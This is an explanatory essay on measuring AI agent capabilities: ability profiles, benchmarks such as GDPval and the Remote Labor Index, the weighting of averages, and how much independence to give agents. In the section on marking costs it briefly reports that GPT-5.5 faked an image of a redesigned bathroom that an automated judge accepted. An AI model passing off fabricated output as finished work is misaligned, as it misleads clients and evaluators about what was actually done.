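But these levels classify systems without measuring how well they perform. A trading agent that loses money on every trade can have the same level of efficacy as one that makes money. The definitions of generality require an agent to work "successfully" in several domains, but they set no pass mark. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both rated G.3, although Claude was much more capable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that researchers still need to find consistent ways to measure the four properties. They suggest, among other options, measuring goal complexity by how long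 the tasks take people, which would make that axis similar to a time horizon.

### Ten cognitive domains

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) base the axes in *A Definition of AGI* on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which sorts human mental abilities into groups using more than a century of test results. They choose ten domains and compare an AI with a well-educated adult in each. Each domain is worth 10 points, for a maximum of 100.

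| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Assessors break each domain into narrower abilities and test those. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth two points each. One part is common sense, which an assessor can test by asking what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the kinds of task but not a fixed set of questions, so assessors can switch to better tests as they appear. However, two assessors who use different questions might give the same model different scores.

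These scores measure competence at exercises rather than jobs. Processing a purchase order takes reading, working memory, planning and perhaps vision, and the framework has no formula for turning scores for these abilities into a chance of success. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their measure does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that their definition excludes autonomous agency and leaves it unclear whether a model may rely on a person's prompting.

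### The demands of a task

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks and models on the same scales. In its simplest example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it falls short on the second scale.

The full method has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as attention and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the task is and its *volume*, which is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. METR's success curve uses that time as its only measure of difficulty.

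Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with a description and three examples for every level. For example, in a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Working out where Sally will look when she returns might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks. Rating them all by hand would have been very expensive, so they used GPT-4o. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a common rating for each question. GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs. Each question also has a nineteenth rating for how hard its answer is to guess.

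The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, for instance, they used only questions where no other demand was higher than this one, and fitted a curve of the model's success rate against the level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, which was 4.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

An ability found this way is more stable than an average score. Llama answered 62% of those questions correctly, and Zhou and colleagues note that adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would push its average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. The ability also depends only on Llama's own results, whereas a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index can change when Epoch AI adds results for other models.

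Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings predict success on new questions. For each model, they trained a simple statistical predictor that received only a question's 19 ratings. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor assigns a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table compares this predictor with a language model trained to predict success from each question's text.

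| Source of the questions | Predictor using the ratings | Predictor using the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings therefore helped most on unfamiliar material. The predicted probabilities also differed from the actual success rates by only 1 to 4 percentage points on average. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the method, gives an accuracy of about 88% for models like GPT-4o. This figure appears to be the paper's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which does not mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

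For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the AUROC fell to 0.71 on new benchmarks. o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, and there were too few very hard ones to show where it would fail. Current models would need a harder set. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that few of their tasks require a model to interact with anything. They measured how well models answer self-contained questions without help, and it is still unknown whether the same ratings would predict success at a task such as claiming travel expenses through a web portal.

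### Occupations and paid projects

Employers usually think in terms of occupations and projects, and some benchmarks are organised this way. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) bases its tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and 220 of the tasks are public. In 2025 the quality of the best models' work was approaching that of experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that GDPval's tasks take an expert a median of 2.34 hours. It adds 83 tasks with a median of four hours, which bring the number of occupations to 80.

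*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used larger jobs. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark has 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork. The projects span 23 domains, including architecture, animation and audio, and took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

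The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (Import AI (2026) quoted 16.1% for Fable 5 at the time.)

The Remote Labor Index measures competence to work unaided more directly than the other profiles, because the agent gets a brief and some files, then works for up to 24 hours without human help. GDPval is also scored on finished work. But Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that an agent could take over a whole profession. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that require direct contact with a client.

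GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both have the categories for a profile, but too few tasks in each category to build one. GDPval's public set has five tasks per occupation, and the Remote Labor Index has about ten projects per domain. Scale Labs says that early successes on the Remote Labor Index were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, but its leaderboard gives each agent a single success rate.

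### Tiers that mix capability and task length

*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta, combines several kinds of axis. The name stands for actuation (carrying out tasks), disambiguation, evaluation, personalization, transparency and safety, and each has its own tiers. At Tier 3 of disambiguation, for example, an agent notices that the request "book a flight" is missing details. At Tier 5, it also asks the user which other airline to try if the first one's website goes down.

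Actuation has one set of tiers for how users can give instructions and another for how long tasks take a person. The second set has five tiers: under a minute, up to an hour, up to a day, up to a week, and longer.

To reach a tier, an agent must score well on tests for that tier and every tier below it. This works if longer tasks are consistently harder. But an agent that finishes day-long programming jobs and can't close a drifting pop-up might fail to reach even Tier 1, depending on which short tasks the tester chose. D'Oro and colleagues hope the tiers will inspire benchmarks, but they provide no tests or pass marks, so for now the tiers only classify agents.

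### How many tasks does a profile need?

The number of tasks needed to estimate a success rate is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the success rate and d is the margin of error at 95% confidence. For a rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is about 96. With GDPval's five tasks per occupation, the margin would be 44 points.

A profile covering ten domains and five task lengths would have 50 cells and need 4,800 independent tasks, 21 times as many as the 228 in METR's collection.

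Repeating the same tasks does surprisingly little to reduce the number of tasks needed. GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. If it had a 50% chance of succeeding at each of those, six attempts at every task would reduce the number of tasks needed from 96 to 69 but raise the number of runs from 96 to 414. Even unlimited attempts would not reduce the number of tasks below 64.

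The developer also has to find out how long the tasks take people. If the five lengths were 15 minutes and 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours, and four professionals attempted each task, the timing alone would take about 330,000 hours, or more than 160 years of full-time work for one person. Three quarters of that time would be spent on the 64-hour tasks. The Remote Labor Index avoided this work by collecting finished projects and asking the freelancers how long they had spent, though they may not have remembered accurately.

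Running and marking the tests is also expensive. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At that limit, running 4,800 projects would cost $720,000 for one agent, excluding the cost of marking.

Automated marking would save money, but the AI judge that the center built was too lenient. The center tuned it to match people's verdicts on earlier models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model, and agents are still weak at operating such software. The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly, so it could help track progress, but its pass rates are too inaccurate to fill in a profile.

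Measuring higher reliability takes even more tasks. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band. An agent that fails one time in 100 has a 5% chance of succeeding at 300 tasks in a row, so a perfect result would be good evidence that an agent fails less often than that. At 300 tasks per cell, a profile with 50 cells would need 15,000 tasks, and the share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%.

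### Pooling results across cells

A developer can reduce the testing needed by *pooling*, which means using results from some cells to improve the estimates for others. If an agent does well at one-hour and four-hour legal tasks, it will probably do well at two-hour ones too.

METR already pools results across task lengths by fitting a success curve with only two parameters, position and steepness, so ten domains need 20 values instead of 50. This method assumes that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a task takes a person. The Center for AI Safety notes that agents still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, but can finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. A falling curve fitted to such data would give misleading values for every cell.

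Even when success does fall with length, pooling can distort the results. Kwa points out that an improvement on long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of 48-minute tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 20-hour tasks. These rates fit METR's formula, and the 80% horizon is 48 minutes. A new version has the same success rates at the two shorter lengths but succeeds at 35% of the 20-hour tasks. This flattens the best-fitting curve, so the 80% horizon falls to about 37 minutes, although the agent hasn't become worse at anything. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but METR doesn't have enough tasks to fit one.

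An analyst can pool across domains in the same way, by predicting the success rate in each cell from the agent's general ability, the domain's usual difficulty and the length of the tasks, then correcting the prediction with the available test results. Suppose the prediction is 60%, but the agent succeeds at only 8 of the 20 tasks in that cell. If true rates typically differ from predictions by 10 percentage points, the best estimate is about 51%.

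The savings depend on how accurate the predictions are. The table shows how many tasks are needed for a margin of 10 points when success is near 50%. The typical error is a standard deviation.

| Typical error of the predictions | Tasks per cell | Tasks for 50 cells |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions used | 96 | 4,800 |
| 20 points | 90 | 4,500 |
| 10 points | 71 | 3,550 |
| 7 points | 45 | 2,250 |
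| 5 points | 0 | 0 |

Even in the last row, a developer would have to test enough cells to make the predictions and check their accuracy. If all agents have parallel profiles, pooling predicts very well, but a single score and a shared table of difficulties would do almost as well. A profile is most useful when an agent has an unusual weakness, and pooling is least useful then because it moves the estimate towards what is normal and partly hides the weakness.

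Zhou and colleagues pool information across tasks by rating every task on the same set of demands, so each question helps measure several abilities at once. The predictor can then estimate a model's success at a new task from the task's ratings alone. This assumes that the ratings capture what makes tasks hard. The lower AUROC on new benchmarks shows that they do so only in part. A smaller set of questions, chosen to avoid repeating the same combinations of demands, produced nearly the same ability profiles. *Scales++* (2025) also uses such ratings to choose a small subset of a benchmark.

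A buyer can reduce testing further by testing only the cells that matter to it. A law firm that wants an agent for four-hour contract reviews needs about 96 such reviews as test tasks, and it may be able to take them from its own files.

### Objections to profiles

One objection is that the categories are arbitrary. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues derived their ten domains from a list of 16 broad human abilities, after excluding six physical or sensory ones. The list has one entry for storing and retrieving long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues split into two domains. If they had kept one domain, scored it as the average of the two and weighted all nine domains equally, GPT-5's total would have been 61% instead of 57%.

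Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also objects to the equal weights and questions whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions should count as generally intelligent. The weighting is mainly a problem for the total, because the profile shows GPT-5's zero for storing memories whatever weight it has.

Researchers can also test whether a category is useful by checking whether success at some of its tasks predicts success at others. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales predicted success about as well as the full set, so the exact list may not matter much. The labels on existing benchmarks are less reliable. For example, one civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also requires considerable ability on most of the other scales. A single rating doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide which tasks to include and how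 much each one counts.

Profiles also go out of date as agents improve. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in nine months. A single rating goes out of date just as quickly, but a profile costs more to replace. Developers can reuse the tasks, the human times and the ratings of demands until the tasks become too easy for agents. They can also use an old profile to make the predictions for a new one if the agent's strengths have stayed roughly the same. The main recurring cost is paying people to mark each release's work on tasks that only people can judge.

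Finally, a profile depends on the tools around the model. Patwardhan and colleagues found that more reasoning effort, more context and better scaffolding all improved results on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, agents produced better work when they revised it after criticism from a second agent. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories may also be misleading for an agent built on it. Reynolds notes that many models make up for poor memory with very long inputs or by looking things up in outside records, so an agent that keeps notes might still remember a user's corrections.

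Testers can treat the model and its harness as one product. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists both for most of its results. Kimi 3.1 Pro in Kimi Code and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code each passed 43.4% of its 122 tasks, but the first took 61 hours in total and the second 177. Testing three harnesses in all 50 cells would take 14,400 runs, compared with 4,800 for one. A few cells may not be enough to measure a harness's effect, because the effect may vary with the kind of work. For example, a tool for operating graphical programs may help a great deal with 3D design and hardly at all with written reports, so a tester would need results from both.

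## What is lost when a profile becomes one number?

A full profile takes a lot of work to build and is awkward to read, so people who have one will often want to average it. An invented example shows what the average leaves out. Two agents work in a company's accounts department, which has three kinds of task.

| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | 95% | 60% |
| Matching invoices to orders | 70% | 60% |
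| Settling disputes with suppliers | 15% | 60% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |

The average can't separate these agents, but hardly any department would find them equally useful.

| How the department uses the agent | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% invoices to read, 10% each of the others | 84.5% | 60% |
| 80% disputes, 10% each of the others | 28.5% | 60% |
| Jobs that need all three steps in a row | 10% | 22% |
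| Equal amounts of reading and matching, no disputes | 82.5% | 60% |
| Kinds of task with at least 90% success | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A's average of 60% is accurate only for a department that does each task equally often. If reading and matching are equally common, A is the better choice whenever disputes make up less than a third of the work.

The average also doesn't show the weakest step. Handling a disputed invoice takes all three steps, so failing at any one of them ruins the result. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the outcomes are independent, which may be wrong, since a badly scanned invoice could cause trouble at every step. B would also do better if each agent's failures overlapped as much as possible, completing 60% of these jobs compared with 15% for A.

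But A is better if the staff are willing to settle disputes themselves. If the company requires 90% reliability before it lets an agent work unsupervised (a threshold that should depend on how serious errors would be), it can hand invoice reading to A and nothing to B.

Catching the two agents' mistakes also takes different amounts of checking. Given 100 tasks of each of the three kinds, each agent fails 120 times, but 85 of A's failures are on disputes, while B fails 40 times at each kind. Suppose the staff can recognise any mistake they check but only have time to check one result in three. If they checked every dispute, they would find 71% of A's mistakes but only 33% of B's.

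### Known and hidden weaknesses

A manager who has seen A's profile will benefit from its unevenness by keeping disputes away from A. If the manager has seen only the average, they have no reason to do this and may give A the disputes first, because disputes take up the most staff time.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), the economist Joshua Gans compares an uneven AI to a bridge. The pylons are what the AI knows, and it has to guess in the spans between them, where longer spans are less safe. Half of the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so the average is 5 metres. Someone who considers spans of up to 6 metres safe might decide to cross. But 80% of the bridge's length is in the long spans, so the average span under a walker's feet is 6.8 metres. This person should stay off the bridge unless they can see the pylons and use only the short spans.

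Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but a walker would still spend 80% of the time on the longer ones. Gans uses this to explain how an AI can improve a lot on average and still surprise its users with failures.

The averages of 5 and 6.8 metres differ because the first counts each span once, whatever its length. A benchmark that sampled tasks in proportion to how often users encounter them would avoid this fault. In the model, users' tasks are also equally likely to fall anywhere on the bridge, but people tend to delegate tasks they expect the agent to complete. An average can therefore overstate or understate how well the agent will perform for a particular user.

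The accounts staff would notice A's trouble with disputes within days, even without a profile. Noticing a similar weakness in a general-purpose agent could take much longer. Gans shows that experience is a slow way to learn which tasks an AI does reliably when tasks differ in many ways, or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks.

### Why no weighting is neutral

Any average of a profile weights its parts, even one that counts every task equally. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses a benchmark with 80 coding tasks, 50 office tasks, 60 security tasks and 70 web tasks. In a plain average across tasks, coding gets 31% of the weight and office work 19%, because the benchmark has more coding tasks. In a smaller version with ten tasks of each kind, both get 25%.

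Statisticians have the same problem with indices that rank countries by competitiveness or quality of life. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produced them. Equal weights can hide the lack of a better basis for choosing weights. An index can also count the same thing twice if two of its indicators measure nearly the same thing. In an index of how ready businesses were for the internet, for example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. But the OECD warns against automatically giving such pairs less weight, because they may still measure different things.

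In an average, a task's weight determines how far a lead on that task can offset a deficit on another, though people usually think of it as a statement of importance. A scores 45 points lower than B on disputes, and its leads of 35 points in reading and 10 in matching offset this exactly. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the company, since reading invoices well won't satisfy a supplier who is angry about a dispute.

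*Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) shows how strange these exchange rates can become when nobody examines them. Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, uses "mashup index" for an index whose producer can freely choose its components and their weights. Gross domestic product isn't one, because it adds up goods at their market prices, and economists have a theory of what prices mean. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Ravallion calculated that the 2010 version implied a value for an extra year of life of $0.50 in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Members of the team behind the index objected that it isn't a complete measure of welfare, so its trade-offs don't express values. Ravallion replied that they are still the rates at which one component can be exchanged for another in the index.

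The choice of weights can change a ranking greatly. In 2010 *Newsweek* magazine ranked Finland first among the "World's Best Countries", but Finland would have fallen to 17th if health had been given all the weight, and China would have risen from 66th to 13th if all the weight had gone to "economic dynamism". These are extreme weights, and many indices change little under milder ones because their components are closely correlated.

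The choice of weights can matter even when the resulting scores are very highly correlated. Two versions of a World Bank index of countries' policies had a correlation of 0.96, though one gave much more weight to governance. But the bank's formula for distributing aid magnified small differences in the index, and Ravallion estimated that the choice of version changed aid by at least 20% for 31 of 77 countries. Scores on agent benchmarks are also correlated, as one would expect if they depended on a general ability, but small differences can still determine which agent a company buys if it buys only the top-ranked one.

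Capability indices use the scores themselves to estimate how informative each benchmark is. Ravallion accepts a similar method for governance indices only where all the components measure the same hidden quantity. The method doesn't solve the problem if users care separately about reading invoices and settling disputes, because a statistical model of the scores doesn't measure how much they value one relative to the other.

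### When tasks disagree about the ranking

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They distinguish benchmarks that average scores from those that use only each task's ranking of the models, for instance by counting how often one model beats another. For the second type, they adapt a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no such benchmark can meet all of these conditions:

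- No single task always decides the overall ranking.
- If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, so adding another model can't change it.
- The benchmark works for every possible combination of rankings.

Counting wins breaks the condition about adding models. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called X, Y and Z, and then add a fourth, W.

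| Number of tasks | Ranking before W joins | Ranking after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

At first, X and Y are tied with ten wins each. After W joins, Y has 19 wins and X has 16, because W loses to Y on all nine tasks but beats X on three. The order of X and Y on each task has not changed.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores. The accounting agents' averages stay at 60% whoever else takes the test. But averages have a related weakness, because marking errors on one task can change the overall comparison without changing which agent is better at that task. Suppose a faulty marking program gives random marks to half of all disputes. B is still better at disputes, but its lead there shrinks by half, so the overall tie becomes a 7.5-point lead for A. If the program gives random marks to half of the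 invoice readings instead, B leads overall by about 6 points.

Zhang and Hardt tested how much such irrelevant changes can alter the overall rankings in real benchmarks. They measured each benchmark's *diversity*, which is 0 if all its tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings look random. They also measured its *sensitivity*, the largest change in the overall ranking that they could produce without changing any task's ranking of the original models. To produce these changes, they added random labels to benchmarks that average scores and weaker models to benchmarks that count wins.

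More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. Among benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when sensitivity was measured by the share of model pairs that changed order, and 0.77 when it was measured by the largest move by any one model. Among benchmarks that count wins, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. OpenLLM, a very diverse benchmark (diversity 0.82), could have 54% of its model pairs reversed, compared with 12% for SuperGLUE (diversity 0.13).

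This trade-off is a pattern observed in 18 benchmarks of language and image models, whereas Arrow's result is a theorem. The sensitivities are worst cases, because a program searched for the most disruptive changes and could randomise nearly all of a task's labels. Rankings may be more stable in ordinary use. Adding random labels to a task affects the ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight, so for averaged scores, weights matter more when tasks disagree more. This complicates ranking general-purpose agents, because their tests should include very different tasks.

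Rankings can be stable if the measures behind them disagree in a simple enough pattern. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studies a benchmark that ranks models by several measures, such as accuracy, speed and answer length. When models are compared in pairs by majority vote among the measures, the results can form a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4. The paper reports such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

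Circles can't arise if the models fit on a line where each measure has one best point and ranks models lower the further they are from it. Gordienko and colleagues found that this held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried, or 41%. Testers can check for this pattern before publishing a ranking. The problem also disappears if agents have parallel profiles.

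### What profiles lose

Profiles show that one agent is better overall than another only if it is at least as good in every cell. A is better at two of the accounting tasks and B at one, and their profiles don't show whether A's two matter more than B's one. Adding cells makes a clear winner less likely. If two agents were equally likely to lead in each cell, independently of the other cells, one of them would lead in every cell in a quarter of comparisons with three cells, but in only about one in 500 with ten. Real agents that are better at one task tend to be better at others too, so clear winners are more common than that. Still, a buyer choosing one agent will often have to weight the cells, perhaps less carefully than a professional tester would.

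A profile also gives companies more numbers to choose from. A's developer could truthfully advertise 95% success with invoices, and B's developer could just as truthfully advertise that B settles four times as many disputes as A. *GardenBench* (2026) describes model providers publishing only the benchmarks on which their models do well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) warns that researchers may cherry-pick when several benchmarks are available.

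It is less clear how much this distorts the overall picture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared capability estimates from two sets of benchmarks, nine on which leading developers had reported results and ten on which they hadn't. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores strategically, but with so few benchmarks, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

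Some results in a profile will look impressive only by luck, because most cells contain few tasks. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60% in each of 50 cells, and testers try 20 tasks per cell. By chance alone, its best cell would probably show about 85% and its worst about 35%. The developer could quote the higher figure and a competitor the lower one.

Combining results reduces this noise. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated the reliability of their conclusions on a scale from 0 to 1. For ranking agents across diverse tasks, spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Adding tasks of the same kind can help much less. Where the main uncertainty came from testing too few scaffolds, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at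 most 0.097. For someone who only wants to know which of two agents is stronger in general, a combined rating is therefore more reliable than a comparison of cells based on few tasks.

A single ranking can also put useful pressure on those near the bottom. The World Bank defended its index of how easy it is to do business in each country by arguing that politicians and journalists understand a single ranking and push for reform. But Ravallion recalls a cabinet minister whose president had told him to improve the country's position quickly. The minister raised it markedly with a few simple legal changes, which he admitted were unlikely to do much for the country's development. An agent's developer could likewise respond to a poor rating by improving whichever of the rated tasks were easiest to improve.

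### Scores that keep part of the profile

A tester could publish the average with a measure of spread. Both agents would average 60%, with a standard deviation of 33 points for A and zero for B. A manager could tell from this that A is uneven but not where, and an agent that was excellent at disputes and terrible at reading would get the same two numbers as A. Readers might also mistake the spread for a margin of error. A range of scores for different workloads is easier to interpret. For the two lopsided workloads in the earlier table, A scores 28.5% on one and 84.5% on the other. The OECD similarly recommends testing whether a country's rank changes under other reasonable weights and publishing the uncertainty.

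The single rating could also be the lowest of the three rates, or an average that penalises low rates. The geometric mean multiplies the three rates and takes the cube root. The harmonic mean, which averages their reciprocals and inverts the result, penalises low rates more.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 60% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 46% | 60% |
| Harmonic mean | 33% | 60% |
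| Minimum | 15% | 60% |

The geometric mean suits jobs that need every step, because its cube is the chance of completing all three (10% for A and 22% for B). But for a department that settles its own disputes, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum would all wrongly favour B.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that such penalties suit claims about general intelligence because brilliance in one domain shouldn't make up for complete failure in another. Across Hendrycks and colleagues' ten cognitive domains, Fourati reports an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5 and a geometric mean of 16%. The proposed measure averages the scores produced by a range of averaging methods, from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean, and gives 24%.

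The 16% geometric mean depends on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories, which would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number. Using 1% instead would raise the mean to about 39%. Fourati also rejects using the minimum alone, because it changes only when the weakest domain improves. The minimum is unusually vulnerable to luck too, as with the perfectly even agent whose worst cell showed 35%.

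Coding benchmarks have had similar trouble. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined a benchmark that measures how much agents speed up existing programs and combines the results with a harmonic mean. The ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in an agent's score. Limiting how much any one task could lower the score changed the positions of six of the eight entries. A score that emphasizes the weakest results is useful if one severe failure would outweigh many successes, but it depends heavily on a few tasks, which testers should check with special care.

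The most useful compromise for a buyer is a score for a stated workload. It weights tasks according to the work that somebody has to do, somewhat as gross domestic product weights goods by their prices. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for office work and other jobs, describes such a score, with tasks weighted by recorded human labour time or by price. It also recommends that testers state the source of their weights.

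Even for a known workload, the rating depends on whether the weights count tasks or hours. Suppose a person needs 5 minutes to read an invoice, 10 minutes to match one and two hours to settle a dispute. In the department where 80% of the tasks are invoices to read, A succeeds at 84.5% of the tasks, but the tasks it succeeds at account for 37% of the working time. The first figure shows how often the staff will have to step in, and the second is closer to how much time they might save.

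*Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found differences this large in estimates of which American jobs AI could affect most. By an earlier study's weights, language models could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping records, but these take up 16% of the working time. For actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, the models could help a great deal with 37% of the tasks, which take up 89% of the time. Weighting tasks by time replaced 11 of the 25 occupations ranked as most affected.

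These time shares are estimates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues combined surveys of how often people do each task with a language model's judgements of which tasks take longer. They checked the resulting ranking of tasks with 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations and found moderate agreement. People in the same occupation can also divide their time very differently, so a company would do better to use its own records.

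Testers could let buyers enter their own workloads, with a default for those who have no figures. Ravallion praises websites that let visitors set their own weights and see the new ranking at once, as the OECD's Better Life Index does for countries. A tester would need a task-by-task profile to calculate such ratings for agents, and buyers would still have to look at it, because the workload often changes once people see what an agent can do. If the accounts staff kept all the disputes for themselves, they would need A's score on the remaining work.

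## Which description should decide how much independence an agent gets?

Whether to let an agent work without approval depends on what a success is worth and what a failure costs, as well as on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a success is worth B to the user, compared with doing the job in person, and a failure costs L. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating the task is worth, on average,

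pB − (1 − p)L.

This is positive when

p > L/(B + L).

| Cost of a failure | Success rate needed | Successes in a row needed as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to B | 50% | 5 |
| 9 times B | 90% | 29 |
| 49 times B | 98% | 149 |

An agent that succeeds at exactly the required rate would have less than a 5% chance of achieving the run of successes in the last column. Tasks where failure does more damage therefore require a more reliable agent and much more testing.

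The rule assumes that gains and losses can be added together. If one large error could bankrupt a company, it should require a higher success rate than the formula gives.

Users can also check an agent's work before it takes effect. Suppose a check costs €3 of somebody's time and catches 80% of mistakes. The table shows the average value of delegating three tasks to an agent that succeeds at each 95% of the time, if each success is worth €20.

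| Task | Cost of a failure | Value without approval | Value with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a shared folder | €20 | €18.00 | €15.80 |
| Paying an invoice | €180 | €10.00 | €14.20 |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | €2,000 | −€81.00 | −€4.00 |

The agent should sort the folder alone and ask before it pays the invoice, and a person should change the bank details. The agent is equally competent at all three tasks, so even a perfect profile of its competence would not show that they need different levels of independence. A profile can give p for each task, which a single average can't, but whoever sets the permissions still has to work out L.

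### How people delegate to a coding agent

Anthropic's February 2026 study shows how much independence users give Claude Code in practice. Most let it work only briefly at a time. The median turn, from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns grew quickly, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed.

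People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some new users may also just not have changed the setting, and people who never came to trust the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

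Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions by agents using Anthropic's public API, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run the code and compare versions before releasing it. In law or medicine, checking a result may take as much expertise as producing it. A check would then cost more than €3 or catch fewer than 80% of mistakes. The freedom that programmers give an agent is therefore a poor guide to how much a lawyer should give it.

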